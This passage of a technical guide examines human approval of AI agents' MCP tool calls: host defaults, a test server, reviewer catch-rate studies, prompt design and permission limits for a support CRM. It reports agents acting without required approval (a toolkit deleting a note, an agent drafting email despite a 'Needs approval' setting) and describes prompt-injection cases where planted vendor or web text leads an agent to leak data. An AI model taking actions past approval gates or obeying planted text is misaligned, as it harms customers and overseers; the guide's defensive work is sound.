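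Prompting is much more effective. In the third row, the host asks about every tool whose server hasn't labelled it read-only or non-destructive, including tools with no label. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that their servers wrongly label as safe. The true share is probably higher, because the program missed many destructive tools, some of which also have misleading labels. Including them raises the share across all 41 hosts to at least 10.6%. Hosts could catch more of these tools by skipping the prompt only for tools labelled read-only, but users would then see even more prompts.

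The share of harmless flagged pairs in which the user has to answer a question rises from 32.5% to 82.6%, which could worsen approval fatigue. The program flagged the tools in these pairs because they looked dangerous, so these figures don't predict the total number of prompts. An ordinary lookup such as get_contact would probably not be flagged. Honest server authors could reduce the number of prompts by labelling harmless tools properly, and a company that runs its own server can do the same.

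The last row shows why servers can't solve the problem alone. If every destructive tool required an answer through elicitation, or through its approval page if it already has one, nothing would run unapproved. But most calls would fail, because most hosts can't relay the question. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, calls would fail even after the user had approved them in the host, because the server can't detect that approval.

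Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain human approval. Servers could then refuse calls only when nobody had been asked. This would help honest hosts and servers work together, but a server would still have to trust the host's declaration.

A company setting up a connection today should configure approval in the host. For any tool that must never run without a person's approval, the company's own CRM server should also refuse the call unless a person approves it. This works only if the host can relay the server's question to a person or the server has its own approval page.

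### Why another study found a different figure

In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) looked at a much larger set of hosts. They searched GitHub for applications that connect to MCP servers, excluding projects with fewer than 10 stars, and found 1,723. They could determine whether 1,714 of them had an approval gate. Of those, 638 (37.2%) had code that holds a tool call until the user allows or denies it.

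This looks close to Yao and colleagues' result that eight of 25 applications (32%) prompt by default under a fixed rule, but the two studies measured different things. Majeed and colleagues checked whether an application's code contains an approval gate, while Yao and colleagues checked whether an ordinary call passes through one under the default settings. An application with a gate that users must switch on could therefore count as gated in Majeed and colleagues' study but not in Yao and colleagues'.

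The chat application 5ire appears in both, with conflicting results. Majeed and colleagues report that it asks before each tool call and lets the user choose to allow the tool always, never or once. Yao and colleagues found no approval step in its default path. The approval setting may be off by default, or the two teams may have read different versions. Someone choosing 5ire would need to try it to find out whether it asks.

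The samples also differ. Yao and colleagues mostly chose the best-known projects of each type, while Majeed and colleagues included many smaller ones. Nearly a third of the applications in the Majeed sample were tools for developers or software for managing servers, rather than assistants for end users.

The larger study also found that 77.2% of applications check each call against a list of servers or tools that the user has enabled. Such a list can keep delete_contact away from the model, but once someone enables the tool, the list allows every call to it without asking. Logging was even more common, at 90.8%, but a log only records the deletion. NextChat, for example, logs each request and then runs it. About a fifth of the applications had neither a list of enabled tools nor an approval gate.

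These labels also came from a model. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini read up to 20 files from each application to look for approval gates and the other controls, so it could have missed a gate in a file it never received. In a check of 30 applications, its accuracy was between 93.1% and 100%, depending on the feature. Both this study and the survey of defaults describe public code, so a company can learn little from them about other companies' internal software or the settings its own staff have chosen.

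### OpenAI's defaults depend on the route

Approval defaults can differ even within one company. OpenAI's Responses API requests approval for remote tool calls by default, but the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents in Python or JavaScript, often doesn't.

An application built with the toolkit can reach an MCP server through a "hosted" tool, in which case the Responses API makes the call, or it can connect directly to a server on the same machine or a remote one. Yao and colleagues found that the toolkit doesn't ask for approval by default on direct connections to local servers. When they ran it, the toolkit deleted a test note without asking. OpenAI documents a require_approval setting for direct connections in the Python version, but developers have to switch it on. For the JavaScript version, OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* lists a filter for withholding tools, but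 no approval setting for direct connections.

Hosted tools can also surprise developers, because their approval setting in the JavaScript toolkit "Defaults to 'never'", while the underlying API requires approval by default. The TypeScript sample in OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* omits the setting, so its calls would run without approval. The Python sample beside it explicitly sets approval to "never".

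Leaving the setting out in Python probably has the opposite effect. The Python guide, OpenAI's *Model context protocol (MCP)*, explains that the toolkit's configuration mirrors what it sends to the API, so the API's default should apply. If two developers omit the setting in different languages, then, only one of their applications might prompt a person for approval.

Suppose the company rewrites its support assistant with the Agents SDK so that its own machines call the CRM server. The old version displayed an approval prompt before every update_contact call, and the code that displays the prompt is still there. Unless the developers also set up approval in the new version, the next change to a customer's phone number will run without anyone being asked to approve it.

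A setting can also behave differently from what its name suggests. In *Response API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that approval was switched off for every tool when the list of tools allowed to skip it was empty. The user had expected an empty list to exempt no tools. This is a single report and may no longer apply, but a company whose code builds that list automatically could have the same problem without noticing.

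### A test with a harmless delete tool

A company can check all this in an afternoon with a stub server, a small test server like the one in the injection runs. The two tools below list and delete made-up notes. In the code, `mcp` is a server object from an MCP library for Python.

```python
notes = {"old draft": "test", "spare note": "test"}

def log(text):
    with open("calls.log", "a") as file:
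        file.write(text + "\n")

@mcp.tool()
def list_notes() -> list[str]:
    """List the titles of all notes."""
    return list(notes)

@mcp.tool()
def delete_note(title: str) -> str:
    """Permanently delete a note."""
    log(f"received: {title}")
    if title not in notes:
        return "No such note."
    del notes[title]
    log(f"deleted: {title}")
    return f"Deleted {title}."
```

The tester connects the server to the host, using the same approval settings as for the real tools, and sets delete_note to "ask". The Responses API must be able to reach the server over the internet or through OpenAI's Secure MCP Tunnel. The tester then asks the assistant to delete the note titled "old draft", and relies on the log to see what happened because the assistant's own account may be wrong. Before every trial except the third, the tester restarts the server and clears the log.

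| Trial | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interactive, refused | Waits for the prompt, checks the log, then refuses | The prompt names delete_note and "old draft", and the log stays empty |
| 2. Interactive, approved | Approves the call | The log shows that the server received the call and deleted one note |
| 3. Second deletion | In the same session, asks the assistant to delete "spare note" | A second prompt appears |
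| 4. Unattended | Runs the first request as a scheduled job or from a script, with nobody available to answer | The host refuses the call or keeps waiting, and the log stays empty |

If the log records a deletion in the first trial before the tester has answered, that tool has no working gate. If the third trial runs without a prompt, the first approval covered more than one call.

The fourth trial matters because a host can ask for approval when a person is present but allow calls without it when running unattended. When Yao and colleagues ran Codex CLI unattended, it refused the deletion because nobody could approve it. Crush prompts during interactive use, but its code approves calls automatically when it runs without a user. A company that tested Crush only interactively could therefore run unattended jobs without realizing that no one is asked to approve their tool calls.

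Two more trials can check elicitation. For these, the tester changes delete_note so that it logs the call, then asks the user, and refuses if it can't get an answer. The log may now show that the server received the call, but it shouldn't show a deletion unless the user said "yes".

| Trial | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Interactive, with elicitation | Approves the host's prompt if there is one, then declines the server's question | The note remains. If the host can't relay questions, the server refuses without asking |
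| 6. Unattended, with elicitation | Runs the same request with nobody available to answer | The note remains because either the host or the server refuses |

In the researchers' own runs, the toolkit fast-agent displayed the server's question and didn't delete the note. Four other hosts hadn't declared support for elicitation, so the server correctly refused.

It's also worth repeating the first trial with delete_note falsely labelled as read-only. If the prompt disappears, the host relies on the server's labels. VS Code, for example, is designed to skip prompts for read-only tools. The company should use such a host only with servers whose labels it trusts, or override the labels with its own settings.

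The tester should use the exact version that staff will use. Yao and colleagues found support for elicitation in the source code of the coding agent opencode, but not in the release they installed.

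## What reviewers see, and how often they catch a bad call

Even when a gate works, an employee may click "Allow" without reading the prompt. They may also read it all and still approve a bad call because the prompt leaves out a fact that would have made them refuse.

### What users of Claude Code approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Shall We Approve?* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

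A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Its argument rests more on a comparison with plans. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are clearly willing to refuse. But a developer may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. A plan also describes a whole piece of work in plain language, while a permission prompt shows one command.

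The 97% figure also covers only the prompts that appeared. Among Claude Code users, 62% have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

To measure whether people notice danger, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 testers recruited through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

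Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a classifier that judges each call in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the other two figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
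| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Willison points out that the automated reviewer would still have let 11% of the commands through. The testers refused only 6 of those 116.

People also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest.

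Anthropic published these results to defend a product change. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans would use the automated reviewer by default, so it suited the company for human reviewers to do poorly. The post also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this study, and a reviewer can get a high catch rate by blocking too much.

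The testers were also doing coding work, where a shell command is harder to read than a change of phone number, and they had no project of their own to lose. A support employee who has just spoken to Dana Ruiz might do far better than 13.6%. But the testers were paid professionals who knew they were being evaluated, and about six in seven approved a command that the researchers had chosen because it was clearly dangerous. A company shouldn't assume that an approval prompt will make its own staff notice a bad call.

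Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice makes sense only if reviewers catch bad calls more reliably when they look at a few important ones than when they click through a hundred routine ones.

### Why attention falls

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people face many approval prompts. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products ask for approval while the agent works. A single request to rework a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts. Clicking "always allow" stops the prompts but lets the agent do more without review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had switched to automatic approval.

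Hospitals have had this problem for longer. Prescribing software warns clinicians when two drugs may interact, and clinicians override between 49% and 96% of these warnings, depending on the health system, according to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*. Many overrides are probably correct. One large medical centre showed staff an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and brought back a more selective version with 75% fewer alerts, which clinicians accepted more readily.

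Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people have too much work and telling useful alerts from useless ones takes effort. The other is desensitisation, in which people stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. If overload is the problem with approval prompts, the layout should make each decision easier. Desensitisation calls for fewer repeats, because a clearer layout won't help much if an employee sees the same prompt 80 times a day.

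Neither general carefulness nor knowledge of the risks seems to stop people from approving actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The highest figure for any single type was 36%, for access to the internet, external services and connected tools, which includes MCP calls. Developers who carefully checked most of their agents' code were hardly more careful about actions, with 61% often approving some type without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

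Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more often careless (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and click through more prompts. The survey relies on people's reports of their own habits and can't show what causes them. Still, the results give a company reason to doubt that a training session about past disasters will make staff read prompts.

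A company also can't rely on its reviewers' confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

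Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

| How the assistant asked | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
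|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| After a model had let routine actions through | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| According to rules the person had set beforehand | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The groups that saw fewer prompts approved more of the unrequested actions they were asked about. In the third group, the person's own rules also decided which actions produced a prompt, so its results are harder to compare with the others. And 18 prompts in under two and a half minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so we can't tell from the study what happens when a company cuts 500 prompts to 50. But people don't automatically use the time they save to read the remaining prompts more carefully.

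Reviewers' decisions depended heavily on what the action looked like. Among people asked to approve each action separately, 88% let the assistant make an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet. Calling the airport seems helpful, and a prompt that describes the action without repeating the original request gives the reader little reason to object.

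### Harmless steps that break a rule together

Some bad calls get past even an attentive reader because nothing in the call is wrong. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give this example:

1. A user gives an agent the job of reconciling invoices from suppliers. The external auditor is to receive "summary totals only".
2. The agent reads a note from a vendor that contains planted instructions, and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
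3. The agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The prompt shows a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file name. Anyone who sees only the third step would approve it, and the auditor would receive the data the user wanted to withhold.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the call to earlier steps. In a local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden address, the reviewer can see the problem in the call's own arguments. An approval gate that shows each call by itself can help with local violations, but the employee can't recognise cumulative ones from it, however carefully they read.

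To find such violations, the host needs a record of where data came from. In the system that Hossain and colleagues built, a new file inherits the recorded sources of everything the agent used to write it. Since report.csv draws on the raw invoice rows, the record links the two. The rule is deliberately cautious because a missing link could hide the leak. It sometimes links a file to a source whose text the file doesn't contain, but checking a false link takes the reviewer only a moment.

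The support assistant could have the same problem without any attachment. Suppose someone submits a new email address for Dana Ruiz through the website's contact form on Monday, and an employee approves the update_contact call. On Tuesday, a colleague asks the assistant to email Dana the details of her last order. The send_email prompt shows Dana's name and the address in her CRM record, so the colleague approves the call. The arguments don't show that the address is one day old and came from a form anyone can fill in.

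### Four prompts for the same decisions

Hossain and colleagues tested how much extra information helps people judge an agent's requests. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four prompt designs. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Six of the 12 requests violated the user's instructions and six were legitimate.

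The simplest prompt had a short description of the action, and the next added the exact tool arguments. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The last contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and summed up their combined effect in a statement above the buttons. In the invoice case, the statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. It didn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the effect with the instructions.

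| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, instructions and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a linked statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

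Most of the improvement came simply from giving people the facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full history than with the short description. Legitimate approvals also fell, but much less, so people weren't simply refusing everything.

The evidence for the linked statement is weaker. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the full history. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so there may be no effect. The evidence that it saves time is slightly stronger, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds per decision and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds. Companies have good reason to show reviewers the history, but the benefit of summarising it in this way is plausible but unproven.

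Even with the best prompt, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, that prompt did no better than the log, perhaps because one statement is too short to explain how data passed through several files. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either design. They also found both of the fuller prompts considerably more demanding than the short description.

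Readers may trust a summary even when it is wrong. In a separate test, the software that tracked the files detected 107 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people notice when a statement leaves something out. They recommend linking each claim to the recorded events so that a reviewer can check it.

### Why the catch rates differ

A catch rate is the share of bad requests that people refuse. Across these studies it ranges from 13.6% to 75.8%.

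| Study and prompt | Bad requests among those reviewed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commands during coding | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked statement | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

Prompt design can't explain the whole range of catch rates. Even with a short description, Hossain's volunteers caught more than three times the share of bad requests that Anthropic's testers did. Part of the reason is probably that bad requests were rarer in Anthropic's test, and a tester who has approved 60 harmless commands expects the next one to be harmless too.

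Psychologists have measured this in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a picture of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and US airport screeners, and describes it as hard to reduce. In cancer screening and baggage checks, well under 1% of cases contain a target, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Reading a tool call is a different task from searching a picture, so these numbers don't apply to approval prompts, but reviewers of tool calls also see long runs of harmless cases.

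Some of these misses are even reasonable. Suppose an unfamiliar email address appears in 80% of bad send_email calls and 5% of good ones. If b is the share of calls that are bad, the chance that a call with an unfamiliar address is bad is:

0.8b / (0.8b + 0.05(1 − b))

When half the calls are bad, as in Hossain's study, a call has a 94% chance of being bad if the reviewer notices the address, so anyone who notices it should refuse. When one call in 500 is bad, that chance is 3%, and an employee who notices the address and approves anyway will be right 97 times out of 100.

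Suppose the prompt gives a more specific clue, such as that the address came from an unverified web form within the past day. If this is true of 80% of bad calls but only 0.1% of good ones, and one call in 500 is bad, the chance that a call with this clue is bad is about 62%. General warnings such as "this message goes outside the company" appear on nearly every email, so reviewers soon ignore them. Prompts should therefore warn only about facts that are unusual in legitimate calls.

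The participants also had different tasks. Hossain's volunteers only judged requests, 12 of them in about 20 minutes, while Anthropic's testers were trying to do coding work that each prompt interrupted. The harms differed as well, since the volunteers compared requests with a user's instructions and the testers had to recognise a dangerous command.

A support team rarely sees bad calls and is interrupted constantly, as in the coding study, but its approval prompts could be as readable as the better ones in Hossain's study. Neither study gives a catch rate that a company can use in a risk assessment for its own CRM.

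### Prompts for update_contact and send_email

Two of the support assistant's tools require approval. For update_contact, a prompt with only the exact arguments would show a contact ID and a phone number. The employee knows the new number but probably not which Dana Ruiz is C-2093. A better prompt adds what they need to decide:

```text
Change a customer's phone number?

Your request    "Dana Ruiz has a new phone number, 555-0142.
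                 Correct her record and send her a confirmation."
Record          C-2093, Dana Ruiz, Denver, last order 3 November
Also found      C-3310, Dana Ruiz, Tampa, last order 12 May
Phone           555-0117  ->  555-0142
Other fields    No change
To undo         Restore 555-0117 from the CRM's change history

[Refuse]   [Change phone number]
```

The employee's request comes first, word for word, because they have to judge the change against it. In interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. Quoting the request also helps employees spot helpful-looking actions they didn't request, which Yan's participants often approved.

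The record line identifies the customer by facts a support employee can check, and the line below shows that the search found someone else with the same name. Old and new values appear side by side. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show old and new code together, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including changes to production databases, without close review. Diffs may not be the cause, but they give the reader something concrete to check.

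For send_email, the prompt needs the complete message and the origin of both the address and the data. This is what Tuesday's colleague should see:

```text
Send this email to an outside address?

Your request    "Email Dana Ruiz the details of her last order."
To              d.ruiz@example.net
Address from    CRM record C-2093, changed yesterday
                from dana@example.com [view change]
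Reason          Website contact form, sender not verified
Subject         Your order 5512
Message         Hello Dana, order 5512 shipped on 3 November.
Data from       Orders database, order 5512 [view lookup]
Effect          Order details would go to an address that
                someone supplied yesterday through the website.
To undo         Not possible after sending

[Refuse]   [Send email]
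```

The effect line connects the message to Monday's change, a connection the employee can't see from the arguments alone. As in Hossain's design, it describes what would happen without telling the employee what to decide. If nothing unusual has happened to the address, the line can state that the order details would go to the customer's usual address.

The company's application should build these prompts from records, not from the model's account of what it did. It can read the current phone number from the CRM just before it shows the prompt, and take earlier lookups from its log of tool calls. Monday's change happened in another employee's session, so the application has to get it from the CRM's change history. If the application can't establish where a value came from, it should show "Source unknown" instead of leaving the line out, because a missing line suggests there is no problem.

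The server must execute the same call the person approved, so the application should bind each approval to the exact arguments and ask again if any of them change.

The text of a request sometimes doesn't show its effects, as with the cleanup script that deleted a developer's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 31 reports of prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. *Shall We Approve?* points out that build and package tools can read a password or delete data without either action appearing in the command.

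A company that uses a ready-made assistant usually can't redesign the prompt, but if it runs the CRM server, it can change the arguments that the prompt displays:

```json
{
  "contact_id": "C-2093",
  "contact_name": "Dana Ruiz",
  "old_phone": "555-0117",
  "new_phone": "555-0142"
}
```

The model supplies these values, so the server has to check the name and old number against the record and reject the call if either is wrong. The employee then sees the old and new numbers together in any host that displays the arguments.

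The company should try this with its own tools before relying on it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June. Even with a permission set to "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without showing an approval prompt, and the browser's log marked the call as not requiring approval. The products have changed since then, but reviewers can't use even a well-designed argument list if the call never produces a prompt.

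### The time that review takes

Suppose the support team's assistant makes 500 tool calls a day. If staff approve each one using a short description, at the median of 16.3 seconds from Hossain's study, the work takes about 2.3 hours. If the company selects 50 calls for review and shows the linked statement, at 33.2 seconds each, it takes about 28 minutes. Showing the linked statement for all 500 calls would take 4.6 hours.

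These figures are rough. The median doesn't reflect the occasional decision that takes several minutes, and the calculation leaves out the time people need to return to their work after each interruption. Employees may also be much faster than study volunteers. The participants in Yan's study who approved every action spent about 8 seconds on each. At that rate, 500 calls would take a little over an hour. If staff answer prompts faster than that, the company should check whether they are still reading them.

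Wrong refusals also waste time. Hossain's participants refused 14.2% of legitimate requests with the linked statement and 8.3% with the short description. If nearly all the calls were legitimate, staff would wrongly refuse about 7 of the 50 selected calls at the first rate, or about 42 of all 500 at the second. The true numbers would probably be lower, because people who rarely see a bad request have less reason to be suspicious.

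Reviewing fewer calls saves time, but it protects the company only if the selected calls include most of the bad ones. Let s be the share of all bad calls that are among the selected 50. At the catch rates in Hossain's study, staff who see the linked statement stop 75.8% of the bad calls they review, or 0.758 × s of all bad calls. Staff who review all 500 with the short description stop 45%. The two arrangements stop the same number of bad calls when s is 0.45 / 0.758, or about 0.59.

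Both catch rates would probably fall when bad calls are rare, but the threshold stays at 59% if they fall in the same proportion. If reviewing 500 calls tires people more than reviewing 50, reviewers could catch more bad calls by checking only the 50, even if that selection included less than 59% of them. At the study's rates, reviewers checking a selection that missed half of the bad calls would catch slightly fewer than if they reviewed everything, but they would save nearly two hours a day.

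## Choosing which calls can run without a person

A company that wants its staff to review only some calls can't pick out the bad ones in advance, but it can work out how much damage a call could do and whether an outsider might be behind it. Three questions are enough for a first decision:

1. Can someone undo the effect?
2. Can the call send data outside the organisation?
3. Has the model read text that an outsider could have written?

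A call that only reads data can run without approval if it can't send data out, regardless of what the model has read. Planted text might cause an unnecessary lookup, but the data stays inside the company as long as every way to send it out requires approval. A call that changes something can run without approval if someone can undo the change, no data leaves the company, and the model has read only text from the company's own staff. Any other call needs a person's approval or a tighter limit on the tool.

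The answers should describe the worst call a tool permits, not the usual one. For example, most emails sent with send_email go to customers, but the tool accepts any address.

| Tool | Can someone undo it? | Can data leave? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_contacts | Nothing to undo | No | Run |
| get_contact | Nothing to undo | No | Run |
| update_contact | Yes, from the CRM's change history | No | Run if the model has read no outsiders' text, otherwise ask |
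| delete_contact | No | No | Withhold |
| run_query | Nothing to undo, with a read-only account | No | Run |
| send_email | No | Yes | Ask |

The table again assumes that the company runs the CRM and orders servers itself and that its application blocks untrusted links and images.

Only update_contact differs from the settings chosen earlier, which always ask. Most products can't make this distinction, because they attach a setting to a tool and ignore what the model has read in the session. A company that builds its own application can keep track of it:

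```python
def needs_person(call, session):
    if call.name in {"search_contacts", "get_contact", "run_query"}:
        return False
    if call.name == "update_contact" and "email" not in call.arguments:
        return session.has_read_outside_text
    return True
```

The application sets `has_read_outside_text` as soon as a result includes a notes field or anything from the website's contact form. The flag stays set until the session ends, because the text stays in the model's context. A person must always approve a change of email address, since later messages will go to the new address. A person must also approve any call to a tool the code doesn't recognise.

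A change history helps only after someone notices the mistake. If the assistant changes the phone number for the wrong Dana Ruiz, months may pass before anyone tries to call her. A company that can't tolerate this should continue to require a person's approval before every update.

### Permissions that depend on the arguments

The code above treats an email address differently from a phone number, which an "always allow" button can't do. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that lets users grant permissions this narrow. It sits between the host and the MCP servers and describes each call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as read, write or delete.

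ConLeash orders calls by risk on each property. A single file is narrower than its folder, which is narrower than the whole computer, and the internal network is narrower than the public internet. A permission r covers a new call c only if c is no broader on all four:

c ≤ r when source(c) ≤ source(r), destination(c) ≤ destination(r), sensitivity(c) ≤ sensitivity(r) and effects(c) ≤ effects(r)

Suppose a user has allowed an agent to read ordinary files in a sales folder into its context.

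| New call | What goes beyond the permission | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read another price list in the folder | Nothing | Runs |
| Search the whole home directory | Source | Asks |
| Read a password file in the folder | Sensitivity | Asks |
| Delete a price list | Effect | Asks |

Some calls can't be ranked against each other by risk. Emailing a harmless file to an outsider has a riskier destination than deleting a local file, but the deletion has a riskier effect, so permission for one never covers the other. When several permissions or bans cover a call, ConLeash applies the most specific one, and it asks the user if the most specific ones conflict.

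Each answer can become a reusable rule. When the agent tries to read utils.py, the user can allow access to that file, its folder, or a larger folder, and later calls within the chosen limit run without a prompt. For an email with an attachment, the options limit both the recipients and the files that the agent may attach. Users can also write bans in plain language, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. ConLeash enforces these bans even if the user has granted a broad permission. It tracks sensitive data through intermediate steps, so compressing a file doesn't remove its label.

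A language model labels each call's four properties, and ordinary software then compares the labels with the rules. The comparison takes 8.2 milliseconds, but labeling takes 4.69 seconds per call unless it is done ahead of time. The model can also mislabel a call, and the software then applies the rules to incorrect labels.

On a benchmark of 984 sequences of tool calls, ConLeash made the right decision for 98.2% of individual calls. It got every call right in 82.6% of the sequences that involved several servers. Li and colleagues derived the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own procedure, so the score mainly shows how consistently the model assigns labels. It can't show that the limits match what users want.

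Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. By ConLeash's definition, 291 of the 1,435 calls went beyond what the developer had previously allowed. ConLeash caught 278 of these, while a tool-wide "always allow" caught none. Many of the 291 calls may have been harmless, such as writes to a different project folder. Since they make up a fifth of all the calls, users could still face a lot of prompts.

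Sixteen people then tried ConLeash in sessions of about an hour. Each did three tasks with it and three with ordinary "Allow" and "Always allow" buttons. They then did three more in which they wrote a ban and worked with a live agent. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons, and existing permissions covered 41.9% of calls. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of their 48 bans. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret.

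Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. But one of the researchers moderated every session, which may have encouraged favourable answers. Also, people who choose narrower permissions don't necessarily refuse more bad calls. In Yan's larger study, people who were prompted according to their own rules still approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw.

The options that the approval prompt offers for send_email matter, because an employee in a hurry might choose a broad one just to stop the prompts. Lasting permission to email a customer's current address is sensible, but permission to email anyone at the same email provider would cover millions of strangers.

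### Limits that don't depend on judgement

A company can also restrict a tool so that a bad call fails whoever approves it. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, these two lines create an account that can read three columns of the orders table:

```sql
CREATE ROLE assistant LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (id, status, shipped_on) ON orders TO assistant;
```

If this account has no other permissions, the database rejects a query that deletes an order or reads a customer's address. The administrator should also check that the account can't call stored functions that change data, because these functions may run with their owner's permissions.

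The company can restrict which orders the database account can see, for example to those from the last 90 days. The MCP server can also cap how many rows it returns, for example at 20 per query. But one query can pack thousands of values into a single row, and the model can send many queries, so the server should also limit the size of each reply and the number of queries in a session. Someone who steals the database password can bypass the server's limits but not the account's permissions, so the most important limits belong in the database.

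For email, the company can fix the recipient. Instead of send_email, the server could offer a narrower tool:

```json
{
  "name": "send_order_update",
  "arguments": { "order_id": 5512 }
}
```

The server looks up the customer who placed the order, takes the address from the CRM, and fills in a standard message with the order's status. The model can't choose the address or add text. If planted text triggers the call, the customer gets an accurate message about their own order.

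Nobody can recall that message once it is sent, so a strict reading of the three questions would still require a person to approve it. The company can reasonably make an exception because the worst outcome is a minor nuisance, especially if the server sends at most one update per order per day. A fixed recipient is only safe if the address on record is correct, so the server should hold the message for review if that address has changed recently.

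These limits have to suit every request, so they can't be used to check whether an employee wanted a particular call. A model with a read-only account will still look up the wrong order if it uses the wrong order number.

### Splitting web search from the CRM

Separating public web search from private lookups, as OpenAI advises, removes a route for data to leak. Suppose an employee asks which customers a supplier's announcement affects. If the model can use both web search and the CRM in one request, an instruction planted on a web page can make it send a customer's email address out in a URL, as in the read-only leak described earlier.

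With the job split as OpenAI recommends, the code looks like this in outline:

```python
facts = client.responses.create(
    model=MODEL,
    tools=[{"type": "web_search"}],
    input="List the products this supplier is discontinuing: " + supplier,
).output_text

answer = client.responses.create(
    model=MODEL,
    tools=[{
        "type": "mcp",
        "server_label": "crm",
        "server_url": CRM_URL,
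        "authorization": EMPLOYEE_TOKEN,
        "allowed_tools": ["search_contacts"],
        "require_approval": "never",
    }],
    input="Which customers use these products?\n" + facts,
)
```

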